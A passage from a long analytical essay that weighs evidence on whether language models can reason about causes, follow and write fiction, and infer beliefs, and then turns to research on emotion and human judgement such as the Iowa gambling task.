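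Those tools are designed for computers to use. Bareinboim (2025) describes an engine that takes a question, a causal model and some data, and determines whether the model and data are enough to compute the answer. According to the summary printed above Pearl's article *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the causal inference found in human thought can be "algorithmitized" to help produce human-level machine intelligence. Fletcher thus cites Pearl in support of nearly the opposite of Pearl's view.

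Pearl gives more support to a milder claim by Fletcher and Benveniste, that people have to supply the causal model, but their version of it still goes too far. They write in a note that causal AI needs a dataset containing all the possible causal variables, but the methods that Bareinboim and colleagues develop allow for common causes that nobody has measured. Search programs also produce candidate causal links that no human suggested, though only among variables that humans chose.

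Fletcher and Benveniste also rely on Bertrand Russell. Russell (1912), in *Notion of Cause*, argues from what physicists do. He writes that physics has stopped looking for causes because there are none, and that the law of causality is a relic that survives, like the monarchy, because people wrongly suppose it does no harm. Lipkind (1979), in *Russell on the Notion of Cause*, quotes Russell's supporting claim that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy. Russell wanted philosophers to drop the word too. His argument is a proposal about science and vocabulary, which Fletcher and Benveniste mistake for a formal proof.

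### What language models have picked up from text

Bareinboim and colleagues class ordinary learning from data as association and reinforcement learning as intervention, since a reinforcement learner acts and observes the results. A language model begins with association, because it is first trained to predict text that others wrote.

But text contains much more information about causes than till receipts do. Doctors write up trials, mechanics explain why engines fail, and parents warn children about stoves. A network that learns to predict such sentences also learns the results of other people's experiments. Most of us also rely on other people's research to know that smoking causes cancer.

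In a 2023 paper, Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They conjectured that a model that answers a causal question correctly is exploiting correlations between causal statements in its training text. If so, the model could reproduce the statement "altitude affects temperature" because people have written it, but would have no means of working it out. Fletcher and Benveniste report that Pearl similarly called such answers a recycling of text and gave this as a main reason why language models generalise badly about causes.

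That year, Kıcıman and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 picked the right direction of cause about 97% of the time on a standard set of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature. This was some 13 points better than earlier methods, but the comparison is uneven because those methods had to find the direction from columns of numbers, while GPT-4 was given the names of the variables and could draw on what people have written about them. The pairs were also public, so its training data may have included some of the answers. Later papers have cited the study differently. Fletcher and Benveniste list it with work that treats language models as inherently correlational, while Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite it for state-of-the-art accuracy on causal tests and add that researchers dispute whether the models really reason about causes.

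To separate reasoning from recall, Jin and colleagues used letters instead of named variables. Each problem in their Corr2Cause test, also from 2023, states which variables correlate and under what conditions, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models scored close to chance. Extra training on such problems raised the scores, but they fell again when the researchers changed the letters or the wording. We would expect this pattern from a system that had learned surface features of the problems rather than a method for solving them.

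Jin and colleagues also built CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions from all three of Pearl's levels. Each question supplies the causal graph and the probabilities, so the model only has to do the calculation. GPT-4 got about 62% right, and about 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. The researchers produced the answer key with a conventional program, so the errors show a limit of GPT-4 and its training, not of computers in general.

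All these scores come from 2023 models and are now out of date. Developers have since trained models to work through long problems and to write and run code. An AI system that can write the toothpaste program doesn't need to do the sum without code, so I would give little weight to a weakness at using a causal model that the question supplies, and more to whether the system can find the causal model itself.

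### Finding the arrows by experiment

Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a system trained only on recordings can learn to experiment. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first changed the variables in a simple simulated system to see which affected which, then used what it found to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When the researchers let them act in new systems, they ran their own experiments and exploited causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

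This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The recordings could not show how a new system worked, but they did contain a strategy for finding out, and the agents got the missing information by intervening. The researchers also found that a language model could learn such a strategy from a few worked examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations.

In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues tested how well language models experiment, using a task from child psychology. Certain objects set off a machine, and the player tries combinations to work out which ones. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but often failed when it took two together. This held across model families and sizes. Human adults also tend to do worse when two objects are required, so this pattern doesn't necessarily suggest a difference in kind.

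### What robust behaviour requires

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, proved that any agent that copes well when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model of those surroundings.

In the toothpaste example, suppose an agent sees whether a shopper has toothpaste and can bet that she will buy a toothbrush. It wins 3 if she does and loses 2 if she doesn't, so it should bet whenever the probability is above 0.4. On a normal day, the probability is 0.50 for shoppers with toothpaste and 0.20 for those without, so it should bet only on those with toothpaste. If we tell the agent that the shop is giving everyone free toothpaste, the probability for a shopper with toothpaste drops to 0.35 and it should stop betting. An agent that relied on the old correlation would keep betting and lose money on average.

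We can even recover the number from the agent's behaviour. Tell it that the shop gives each shopper free paste with probability *q* and otherwise leaves her to choose. Among people with paste, the proportion who buy a brush is then

(0.25 + 0.10*q*) / (0.50 + 0.50*q*)

and this falls to 0.4 when *q* is 0.5. If a perfect agent stops betting at exactly that point, anyone who knows the normal sales figures can deduce that P(brush | do(paste)) is 0.35. Richens and Everitt's proof works in a similar way. It uses mixtures of changes to find the points where the agent's best choice flips, and reconstructs the graph and the probabilities from those points. They also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated small environments.

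The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every "local" change to every variable in its environment, and under every mixture of such changes. A local change fixes, shifts or flips a variable without regard to the others.
- The agent knows which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to notice the change for itself.
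- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the decision doesn't itself alter the environment. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, but treating one does not.

The result also has exceptions, but only in finely tuned environments that have probability zero. A perfect agent yields an exact causal model of everything that affects its reward. A slightly imperfect agent yields an approximate model that may miss weak causes. The model's error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of perfect. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose actions change their surroundings. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to such agents.

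Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's choices contain the same information as the model. The agent needn't have anything like a diagram inside it. Fletcher could also reply that no computer will ever be so robust. The theorem doesn't rule that out, and Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model from training data that don't determine one. But the theorem holds for any architecture, so if he grants that a machine copes with all these changes, he must also grant that it has more than correlations.

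### Causes that nobody has listed

In all this work, somebody has already chosen the variables. A structural causal model starts from a fixed list of them, and Richens and Everitt set aside changes that add to the list. Great causal discoveries often added to it. Fletcher and Benveniste mention the nineteenth-century doctors who stopped attributing disease to dangerous smells and attributed it to germs instead. A search program with data on smells, crowding and fever might have found that smells don't cause fever, and with luck that some unmeasured cause was at work, but it would not have come up with the idea of germs.

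Learned systems are less confined, because nobody gives a neural network a list of concepts. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It received only sequences of moves, yet it formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. So a network can form a variable that does not appear in its data. This was an easy case, though, because the state of the board determines which moves are legal in every game, and people already knew about boards.

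In medicine or war, the first evidence of a new cause may be a few unusual cases. A language model can propose what the cause is, by analogy with others it has read about, and someone can then test the proposal by experiment. Pearl's hierarchy allows for this in machines just as it does in people, but it gives no reason to expect the proposals to be good.

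## How well do language models understand and write stories?

If computers cannot think in stories, as Fletcher claims, language models should fail at fiction in ways that more training doesn't fix. When he and his critics argued about this in *Narrative* in 2022, there was little to test. Models can now process a whole novel at once, and researchers have measured how well they follow it.

Reading and writing fiction take several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. In a detective story, for example, a guest called Clara might leave the dinner table to fetch her shawl, and a maid might later find the host dead upstairs. Readers follow the plot by keeping track of where everybody was. They infer beliefs when they realize that the butler, who didn't see Clara leave, thinks she stayed at the table all evening. After the body is found, they reinterpret the shawl as an excuse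 to go upstairs. The author has to write the story so that the errand seems innocent at first but incriminates Clara later.

### Following a novel

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can follow a whole book. It introduces NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 works of fiction. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so a model could not rely on years of reviews and study guides. People who had read the books wrote most of the claims. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event, in nearly the same words. The model receives the full text of the book, almost 100,000 words on average, with one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing scores about 25%, and answering "true" every time scores zero despite being right on half the claims.

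The NoCha website gives an example pair of claims about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a skilled character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the supposed key is the cure for a poison. You have to realize this to understand why she fails, but a model might judge both claims correctly by finding a sentence that mentions her failure.

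In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, judging 55.8% of pairs correctly, and every model with publicly available weights scored below chance. Readers of the same books agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97.4%. If their mistakes fell at random, they would get about 95% of pairs right. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle and 41.6% on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book. Even when they labelled a claim correctly, their explanations were often wrong.

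These models are now several generations old. In February 2025, *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, led with 67.4%. That score was still far below that of human readers.

Later models did better on another test, Fiction.liveBench. Epoch AI describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories, with answers that depend on understanding chronology, characters' minds and what the text only implies. Each story comes in several lengths. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, o3 answered every question correctly at 128,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. A later table in The Decoder shows o3's score falling sharply at 192,000 tokens, near its input limit, while a newer version of Gemini stayed above 90%. Each answer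 is worth almost three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

In a more recent test, *Narrative World Model* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 176 questions that each depend on several parts of a story. The model answered all of them correctly when given only the relevant chapters, but missed 18 when given excerpts chosen by a retrieval program. It did no better than that when given every earlier chapter, typically about 80,000 tokens, which contained all the evidence. It did worst on questions about the story's dramatic shape over a long stretch. So this model could make the necessary inferences but still could not reliably pick out the evidence for them.

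*NovelHopQA* (2025) had found something similar in earlier models. Their accuracy fell as the text grew longer and as questions required more steps. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested how well people and models keep track of the characters and objects in a story, including where they are and how they relate to each other. Both people and models did worse as the situation became more complicated. Models' accuracy rose with their size, and the larger models beat people.

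Models have become better at plot with size and training, and the remaining gap between them and people looks like a difference in degree. However, some of the evidence is limited. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of 68 papers, found that researchers have largely neglected how models handle time in narrative.

### What the butler believes

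Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend. In the classic test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. A child passes the test if she says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. To do this, she has to separate Maxi's belief from what she knows.

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models tests of this kind. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tests and compared GPT-4 with adults. GPT-4 matched the adults on false beliefs and did better on irony, but it did badly at recognising a faux pas,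 where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. When the researchers instead asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 answered well. It had seemingly made the inference earlier without committing to it, because the story never stated what the speaker knew.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, objected in 2023 that small changes to the stories made the models fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was chocolate. This suggests that the model was following the familiar outline of the test, which casts doubt on the correct answers to the original version as well.

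*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that newer models that reason before answering are more robust on tests of this kind. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the performance of leading models as brittle.

The same survey also describes an experiment on the internal activity of two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Researchers recorded this activity while the models read false-belief stories, then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a particular fact from the activity. One probe could recover what the character believed and another what was true, so the models represented both at once. Shifting the activity in the direction a probe had identified changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probe had not been trained for, so the models were using this information. Larger models represented beliefs more reliably,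 which again points to a difference in degree.

### Judging poems and stories

Judgments of machine writing depend heavily on who is judging. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed people poems by famous English-language poets mixed with imitations by ChatGPT. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which, because they tended to take the machine's poems for human ones. They also rated the machine's poems more highly than the poets'. But most of these readers seldom read poetry, and Elkins points out that much of the most prized poetry is harder to enjoy at first sight than the machine's. The study shows that ChatGPT could write verse that the public likes, but it does not establish that ChatGPT wrote as well as the poets.

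The stories are also very alike, which readers who see only one at a time will miss. Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, for 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries and territories. In nearly all of them, the hero lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. The prompts differed only in the nationality, so the result may exaggerate how repetitive the model would be in normal use. It is also unfair to compare fifty stories from one model with stories by fifty different people, as even a good novelist would probably repeat herself if she had to answer the same request fifty times. Still, few novelists would use the same plot for every country. Elkins describes a student project in her laboratory, by Maisie Brigham, that found the same names, places and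 occupations recurring across five AI systems.

Expert readers have judged stories by language models more harshly than the public has. In a 2024 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, professional writers checked stories against a list of creative qualities, such as whether the characters had depth. Stories by professionals passed three to ten times as many of these checks as stories by language models.

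Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon ran a blind comparison in 2025 in which writers with graduate training and several AI systems imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the systems worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts preferred its passages to the human ones, both as imitations and for their quality as writing. The study shows that a model can master prose style, but a good passage of 450 words doesn't need a plot, so it remains unclear from this study whether a model can construct a novel.

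### Elkins's three obstacles

Elkins has tried to explain why longer fiction is hard for language models. She begins with what she calls the AI-fiction paradox. Developers want modern novels for training data so much that some have risked lawsuits over pirated copies, yet the models trained on these novels are poor at writing them. She identifies three obstacles.

Elkins first discusses narrative causation. Events in a good plot surprise us when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Even in a romance, where we know from the start that the couple will end up together, we should not be able to see how. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth into realising that she has misjudged him, though Austen has already planted evidence of his decency and of Wickham's evasiveness. Elkins argues that language models are badly suited to writing such plots because they generate text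 forwards, one token at a time, and favour what is likely to come next. In her view, they have no mechanism for working backwards from an intended effect, or for keeping several possible plots open until they can choose the best.

The second obstacle is what she calls informational revaluation. In most writing, authors repeat or emphasise what matters, so a system can use prominence to judge importance. Fiction often gives important details little emphasis. A mystery may introduce the murderer as one more guest at dinner, and Clara's shawl gets a single line. When the truth comes out, the reader sees the importance of these earlier details. Elkins says that a model's attention weights, which govern how much each piece of text influences the processing of another, "cannot be retrospectively revised" in the light of later events.

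Her third obstacle is emotion. Since 2018, Elkins and Chun have used software to score the sentences of hundreds of novels as positive or negative, and smoothed the scores into a curve for each novel. They found strong rises and falls even in novels with very little plot, such as Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. Elkins thinks this curve may matter more to a story's structure than the events do. To produce it, a writer has to coordinate feeling in single words, in the rhythm of sentences, in scenes and over the whole book, so that the prose starts to darken long before a disaster arrives. She cites a reviewer of *Death of an Author*, a largely AI-generated novella from 2023, who complained of an "eerie placidity" even when something alarming was happening.

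Elkins finds it hard to imagine that the limits on machine-written fiction are permanent, and she worries about what will happen when they disappear. A system that could move readers as novelists do could also manipulate them with stories tailored to each person, so she regards the flatness of current machine fiction as an accidental safeguard. Her disagreement with Fletcher therefore remains as wide as it was in 2022, even though both now say that machines write fiction poorly.

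### Can a model that writes forwards plan ahead?

Elkins describes real weaknesses, but her explanation of them in terms of the models' design is less convincing. Writing from beginning to end does not limit which stories a system can write. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

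Suppose an author writes two kinds of mystery equally often. In one, Clara fetches her shawl and turns out to be the murderer. In the other, she stays at the table and the doctor is the murderer. A perfect next-token predictor of these mysteries would have Clara fetch her shawl half the time and make her the murderer in those stories and no others, so the clue would always fit the ending.

Predicting where a clever author will put a clue may require working out how the story could end. No real model predicts perfectly, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when completing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".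 When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The model had therefore selected an ending and chosen the earlier words to reach it. Elkins says current systems lack a mechanism for working backwards from an intended effect, but this is one. The model had also kept more than one possible ending available. However, its plan covered only one line of verse, while a novelist's may cover 100,000 words, and the experiment doesn't show how far ahead a model can plan.

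The claim about attention is partly right. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each token draws information from earlier ones through attention. In simplified form, the network stores a list of numbers called a key for every earlier token, and computes another list called a query for the token it is now processing. The more closely a key matches the query, the higher that earlier token's score *s*. The weight of token *j* is then

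*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

where the sum covers all the tokens available. The stored keys stay the same, as Elkins says, but every new token brings a new query, and the network computes the weights afresh. Here is how this could work for three details from the dinner party, with invented scores:

| Earlier detail | Score while guests discuss the meal | Weight | Score after the maid finds the body | Weight |
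|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's shawl | 0 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.91 |
| The cold soup | 2 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The rain outside | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |

The discovery of the body makes the shawl the most important of the three, though nothing stored about it has changed. A real model does this with many sets of weights at once, over thousands of tokens. It can still fail if, for instance, the network stored too little information about the shawl or thousands of other details outweigh it. That would fit the results for Opus 4.8, which answered correctly when it had the right chapters but missed things when it had all the chapters. But the problem there is finding the right detail in a long text, not being unable to revalue it.

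A model can also write down what it has realised. If it writes "the shawl gave Clara a reason to go upstairs" while reasoning, that sentence becomes part of the text it draws on from then on. Novelists usually need more than one draft to get their clues right, and an AI agent can work in drafts too. It can outline a novel, draft it, reread the opening knowing the ending, and then plant a better clue. Elkins herself suggests generating several versions and judging them afterwards, and says the only method her group has found to work is going through repeated drafts with a person.

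### Why is machine fiction so bland?

Elkins also blames training, and her argument here is stronger. She and Chun had trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the work of single authors, and got distinctive voices, complex metaphors and some odd jokes. Later models were trained extensively to be safe, helpful and reliable, which Elkins thinks suppressed the conflict and risk that stories need. A company selling an office assistant has little reason to reward menacing writing during training. The studies that found the most sameness also used standard settings and generic requests, while she and Chun adjusted the settings and chose the training texts.

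We can separate the two explanations by holding the architecture constant and changing something else. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did this, in effect, when they trained ChatGPT on individual authors' work and reversed the experts' verdict. Pham and colleagues did it for reading. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about older novels, with reasoning that showed which events made each claim true or false. With the same architecture, its NoCha score rose from 16.5% to 32.2%, though this is still low.

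In a study Elkins cites, Tian and colleagues (2024) found that machine stories were uniformly positive and lacked tension. When they gave the models explicit information about story arcs, turning points and emotion, the stories improved by more than 40% on measures such as suspense. Elkins takes this as a sign that the fault lies partly in the models' architecture. But the researchers improved the stories without changing the architecture, so the result suggests that the models could produce more tension than they normally do.

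Brigham found that five systems repeat the same names and themes, but the cause is unclear. The systems may resemble each other because they are all language models, or because their developers use overlapping data and similar training methods.

Training and instructions seem to account for most of the blandness in short pieces. The case for blaming architecture is stronger for novels. Elkins admits that even the livelier early models could not keep a long story coherent, and no result described here shows a model doing so without human help. But this failure may also come from training. Developers can automatically check a proof or run a program, and reward a model for getting it right. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score whether a novel's ending was both surprising and inevitable, and a person needs many hours to read and judge a novel.

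### Performance and understanding

Results like these show that language models can follow the plot of a long story, usually work out what its characters believe, and write short passages that experts admire. They do so less reliably as the text gets longer, and researchers have not shown that models can write a good novel. Whether this amounts to understanding is more contentious. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Kosinski's dilemma about tests of theory of mind. Either models that pass the tests have theory of mind, or the tests are not valid and we should reconsider what they tell us about children.

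One way to resolve this is to look at how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. A model that only matched phrases would not need internal machinery specific to stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for such machinery in three fairly small models. They identified patterns of internal activity that were stronger the more a text resembled a story, with characters who act, events in sequence and a world the reader can picture. When they switched off 1,211 of these patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.1% of the total, the model became worse at predicting text, especially story-like text. The correlation between how story-like a text was and how much worse the model's predictions became was 0.84, compared with 0.04 when they switched off the same number of patterns at random.

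Removing the patterns also made the two larger models' stories less story-like. Those models became worse at choosing the right ending for a short story and at answering questions about causes in personal anecdotes, while their answers on elementary science suffered less. The patterns only partly matched literary theory. Some seemed to specialise in characters and some in the order of events, but none clearly specialised in world-building, and others had more to do with grammar. Still, the models developed all of them by learning to predict text, which is further evidence against Fletcher and Benveniste's claim about hand-coding.

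Someone can accept all this and still say that a machine does not understand grief because it has never lost anybody. Yang (2026), in *AI Systems as a Mirror to Reaffirm the Significance of Human Storytelling*, makes an argument of this kind using the Chinese word *xin*, which means both heart and mind. For the classical critic Liu Xie, good writing came from the author's *xin*, and so from the author's life. Yang asked ChatGPT and a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu what Liu Xie would say about AI writing, and both replied that it may be polished but lacks *xin*. Models trained on human opinions often repeat them, so this agreement is not evidence. But the argument about lived experience doesn't depend on it, and no score on NoCha could refute that argument, because it concerns where a story comes from, and two stories with exactly the same words could have different origins.

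## What does emotion contribute to human judgement and courage?

Emotions are experiences that also change what people do, and psychologists can measure the change. If emotion contributes something to human judgement that no other process can, a machine without emotion should make worse decisions than people in the same situation. If other processes can contribute the same thing, a lack of emotion need not limit what the machine can achieve, though it may matter for other reasons.

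### Four accounts of emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, he described a man he called Elliot, whose surgeons had removed a tumour from this area. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job and then his savings through a series of bad decisions. He also seemed to feel very little. Damasio concluded that people need emotion to choose sensibly, and proposed that it works through somatic markers, which are bodily reactions that experience has linked to particular outcomes. For example, if the guide whose path lies under a landslide once nearly drowned, her stomach may tighten when she thinks of crossing the river, leading her to drop that option before working out its risks. Damasio thought that these markers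 can operate unconsciously, and that the brain can simulate the reaction without involving the body.

Appraisal theorists, beginning with Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus in the 1960s, trace emotions to how people evaluate events in relation to their goals. The guide feels fear if she thinks the landslide could trap her party, anger if she blames a quarry for it, and relief if she thinks the party has narrowly escaped it. In a 1964 experiment, Lazarus and colleagues showed people a film of a painful initiation rite, and viewers sweated less if the soundtrack played down the harm.

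Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, holds that the brain constructs emotions by interpreting sensations from the body with concepts learned from other people. It can interpret a racing heart as fear before an exam and as excitement before a party, so she doesn't expect either emotion to have a fixed pattern of bodily changes. Her critics point out that stimulating certain brain circuits in animals reliably makes them freeze or flee. Barrett replies that freezing is a behaviour, and that an animal may freeze without feeling what we call fear.

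Fletcher thinks emotion tells us how our own plan is going, and he contrasts this view with courses in emotional intelligence (EQ). In Operation: Human's *The Primal Power of Emotion*, he says these courses reduce emotion to logic because they teach people to identify someone else's feeling and equate it with one of their own.

The idea that emotions monitor plans is older than Fletcher's work. In 1987 the psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people feel happy when parts of a plan succeed, angry when something blocks it, sad when a major plan fails and anxious when their safety is at risk. This is close to Fletcher's view, but Oatley and Johnson-Laird presented theirs as a computational theory, in which emotions switch a system from one priority to another. So someone can agree with Fletcher about what emotion does without agreeing that computers could never do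 it.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara designed a card game to reproduce the trouble that patients like Elliot have in daily life. The player gets 2,000 dollars in play money and turns over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists what the decks contain:

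| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Five, adding up to 1,250 | −250 |
| B | 100 | One of 1,250 | −250 |
| C | 50 | Five, adding up to 250 | +250 |
| D | 50 | One of 250 | +250 |

Players don't know these figures, or that the game ends after 100 cards. Decks A and B look better at first. Deck B pays 100 per card until a loss of 1,250, around the ninth card, wipes out everything it has paid. Someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose about 2,500, more than the original loan, while someone who kept to C and D would gain about 2,500.

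Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published their best-known result in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They repeatedly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage what they thought was going on. They also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a rough measure of arousal. Healthy players soon began to sweat in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. They also began to prefer the good decks, and both changes came before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never developed this advance reaction and kept choosing badly. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that the patients did sweat after winning or losing, and that several worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

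The experiment became famous for the claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why, but its questions may have been too vague to reveal what players knew. Bechara's team asked them to say all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave these questions to 20 students and more specific ones to another 20, such as how much they expected to win or lose on average from each deck. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most students who got the specific questions could already identify a deck that had done well for them so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also report enough about wins and losses to justify the choice, and the students described the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. The original players' sweating might therefore have resulted from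 what they knew and played no part in guiding their choices.

Maia and McClelland also drew on experiments by other groups. Tomb and colleagues altered the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still chose them, which suggests that sweating may reflect how much is at stake. Fellows and Farah changed the order of the cards so that the bad decks, A and B, no longer started with a run of wins. Patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people in this version, so the patients' difficulty may be in giving up a choice that used to pay.

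In reply, Bechara and colleagues wrote that people need an emotional signal, conscious or not, to connect what they know with what they do. They said their theory doesn't require players to be ignorant, and that patients who know the right answer but lack the signal still choose badly. They added that anyone who abandons a deck needs a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker.

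The case of the informed patients is a good reply, since nothing that healthy students know can explain why those patients kept losing. But it doesn't establish that a lack of emotion was the cause. Maia and McClelland suggest that the damage could have separately cut the connections from knowledge to behaviour and from knowledge to sweating. The argument about stop signals is a poor defence of the theory, because if we count whatever makes a person stop as emotion, no result on this task could show somebody deciding without it.

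Later evidence supports a weak link between sweating and success. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of healthy players. Across the 15 studies with suitable data, sweating before a choice had a correlation of 0.22 with performance, so it accounted for about 5% of the differences in how well people played. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was a smaller effect (*r* = 0.10), and publication bias may have inflated both figures.

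The signal also probably doesn't have to come from the body. In 2001, North and O'Carroll found that people who had lost most sensation below the neck after spinal injuries there did about as well on the task as uninjured people. Damasio could answer that some bodily signals reach the brain by other nerves, or that the brain simulates them. But if a simulation is enough, the decision needs a quick, learned signal that an option is good or bad, and the theory gives no reason why only a living body could supply one. A simple learning program, for example, can learn to choose decks C and D more often.

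### When emotion makes decisions worse

Damasio had a patient with ventromedial damage who drove to an appointment on icy roads. He watched another driver brake in panic and skid off the road, then drove calmly over the same patch. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and the patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. His lack of emotion helped him on the ice, where the right response was clear, but hindered him when he only needed to pick between two nearly equal options.

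Bechara and colleagues accept that patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion sometimes decide better than healthy people. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, players had 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50. Betting every time makes sense because each bet returns $1.25 on average. Healthy players bet in 58% of the rounds and were especially reluctant after a loss. The patients bet in 84% of the rounds and ended up with more money.

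Strong fear can also make people choose the greater danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans were afraid to fly and drove long distances instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year.

Fletcher's theory needs to allow for false alarms of this sort. Someone who has a panic attack in a supermarket may have a good plan for doing the shopping. If emotion is a signal of how our plans are going, it is sometimes badly wrong, and people need another way to check it. A machine without emotion would lack this useful signal but would also avoid these mistakes.

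### Fletcher's evidence from the Army

Much of the support for this theory comes from US Army Special Operations. Fletcher says that he and the Army's trainers determined together that the existing courses already trained emotion and his other three faculties, and that he designed an alternative to EQ training at the request of Special Operations. The Army was both a source of the theory and a place where he tried it out. If he derived the theory from what these soldiers already did well, their success isn't an independent test of it.

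The exercises in Fletcher and Benveniste's book ask people to speculate about why something happened and what would follow if things were different. More advanced exercises train them to notice exceptional information and to use conflict. Fletcher and Benveniste write that the US Army independently validated the exercises, and that scientific trials found gains in creative problem-solving, resilience and self-efficacy, the belief in one's ability to achieve goals. Children as young as eight took part.

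Even if we accept all these results, they leave the theory of emotion largely untested. A course could make people more inventive and confident without Fletcher being right about what fear signifies. To test whether the narrative training is what helps, researchers would need to randomly assign people to his course or to one on something else that was just as long and taught with as much enthusiasm. Some months later, assessors who didn't know which course each person had taken would judge how well the participants handled unfamiliar problems. Measuring confidence instead would be a poor substitute, since people can become more confident without getting better at solving problems.

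In 2023 the Army gave Fletcher a commendation medal for his research with Special Operations. We can infer that senior officers valued the work, but not how much the soldiers improved, or whether another good course would have helped them as much. The human resources executives he surveyed told him that ordinary leadership courses don't produce leaders, which is a reason to try something different but not evidence that his course works. Nobody in these accounts compared the soldiers with a computer, so we can't tell from them whether a computer could make equally good plans.

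### Courage with and without fear

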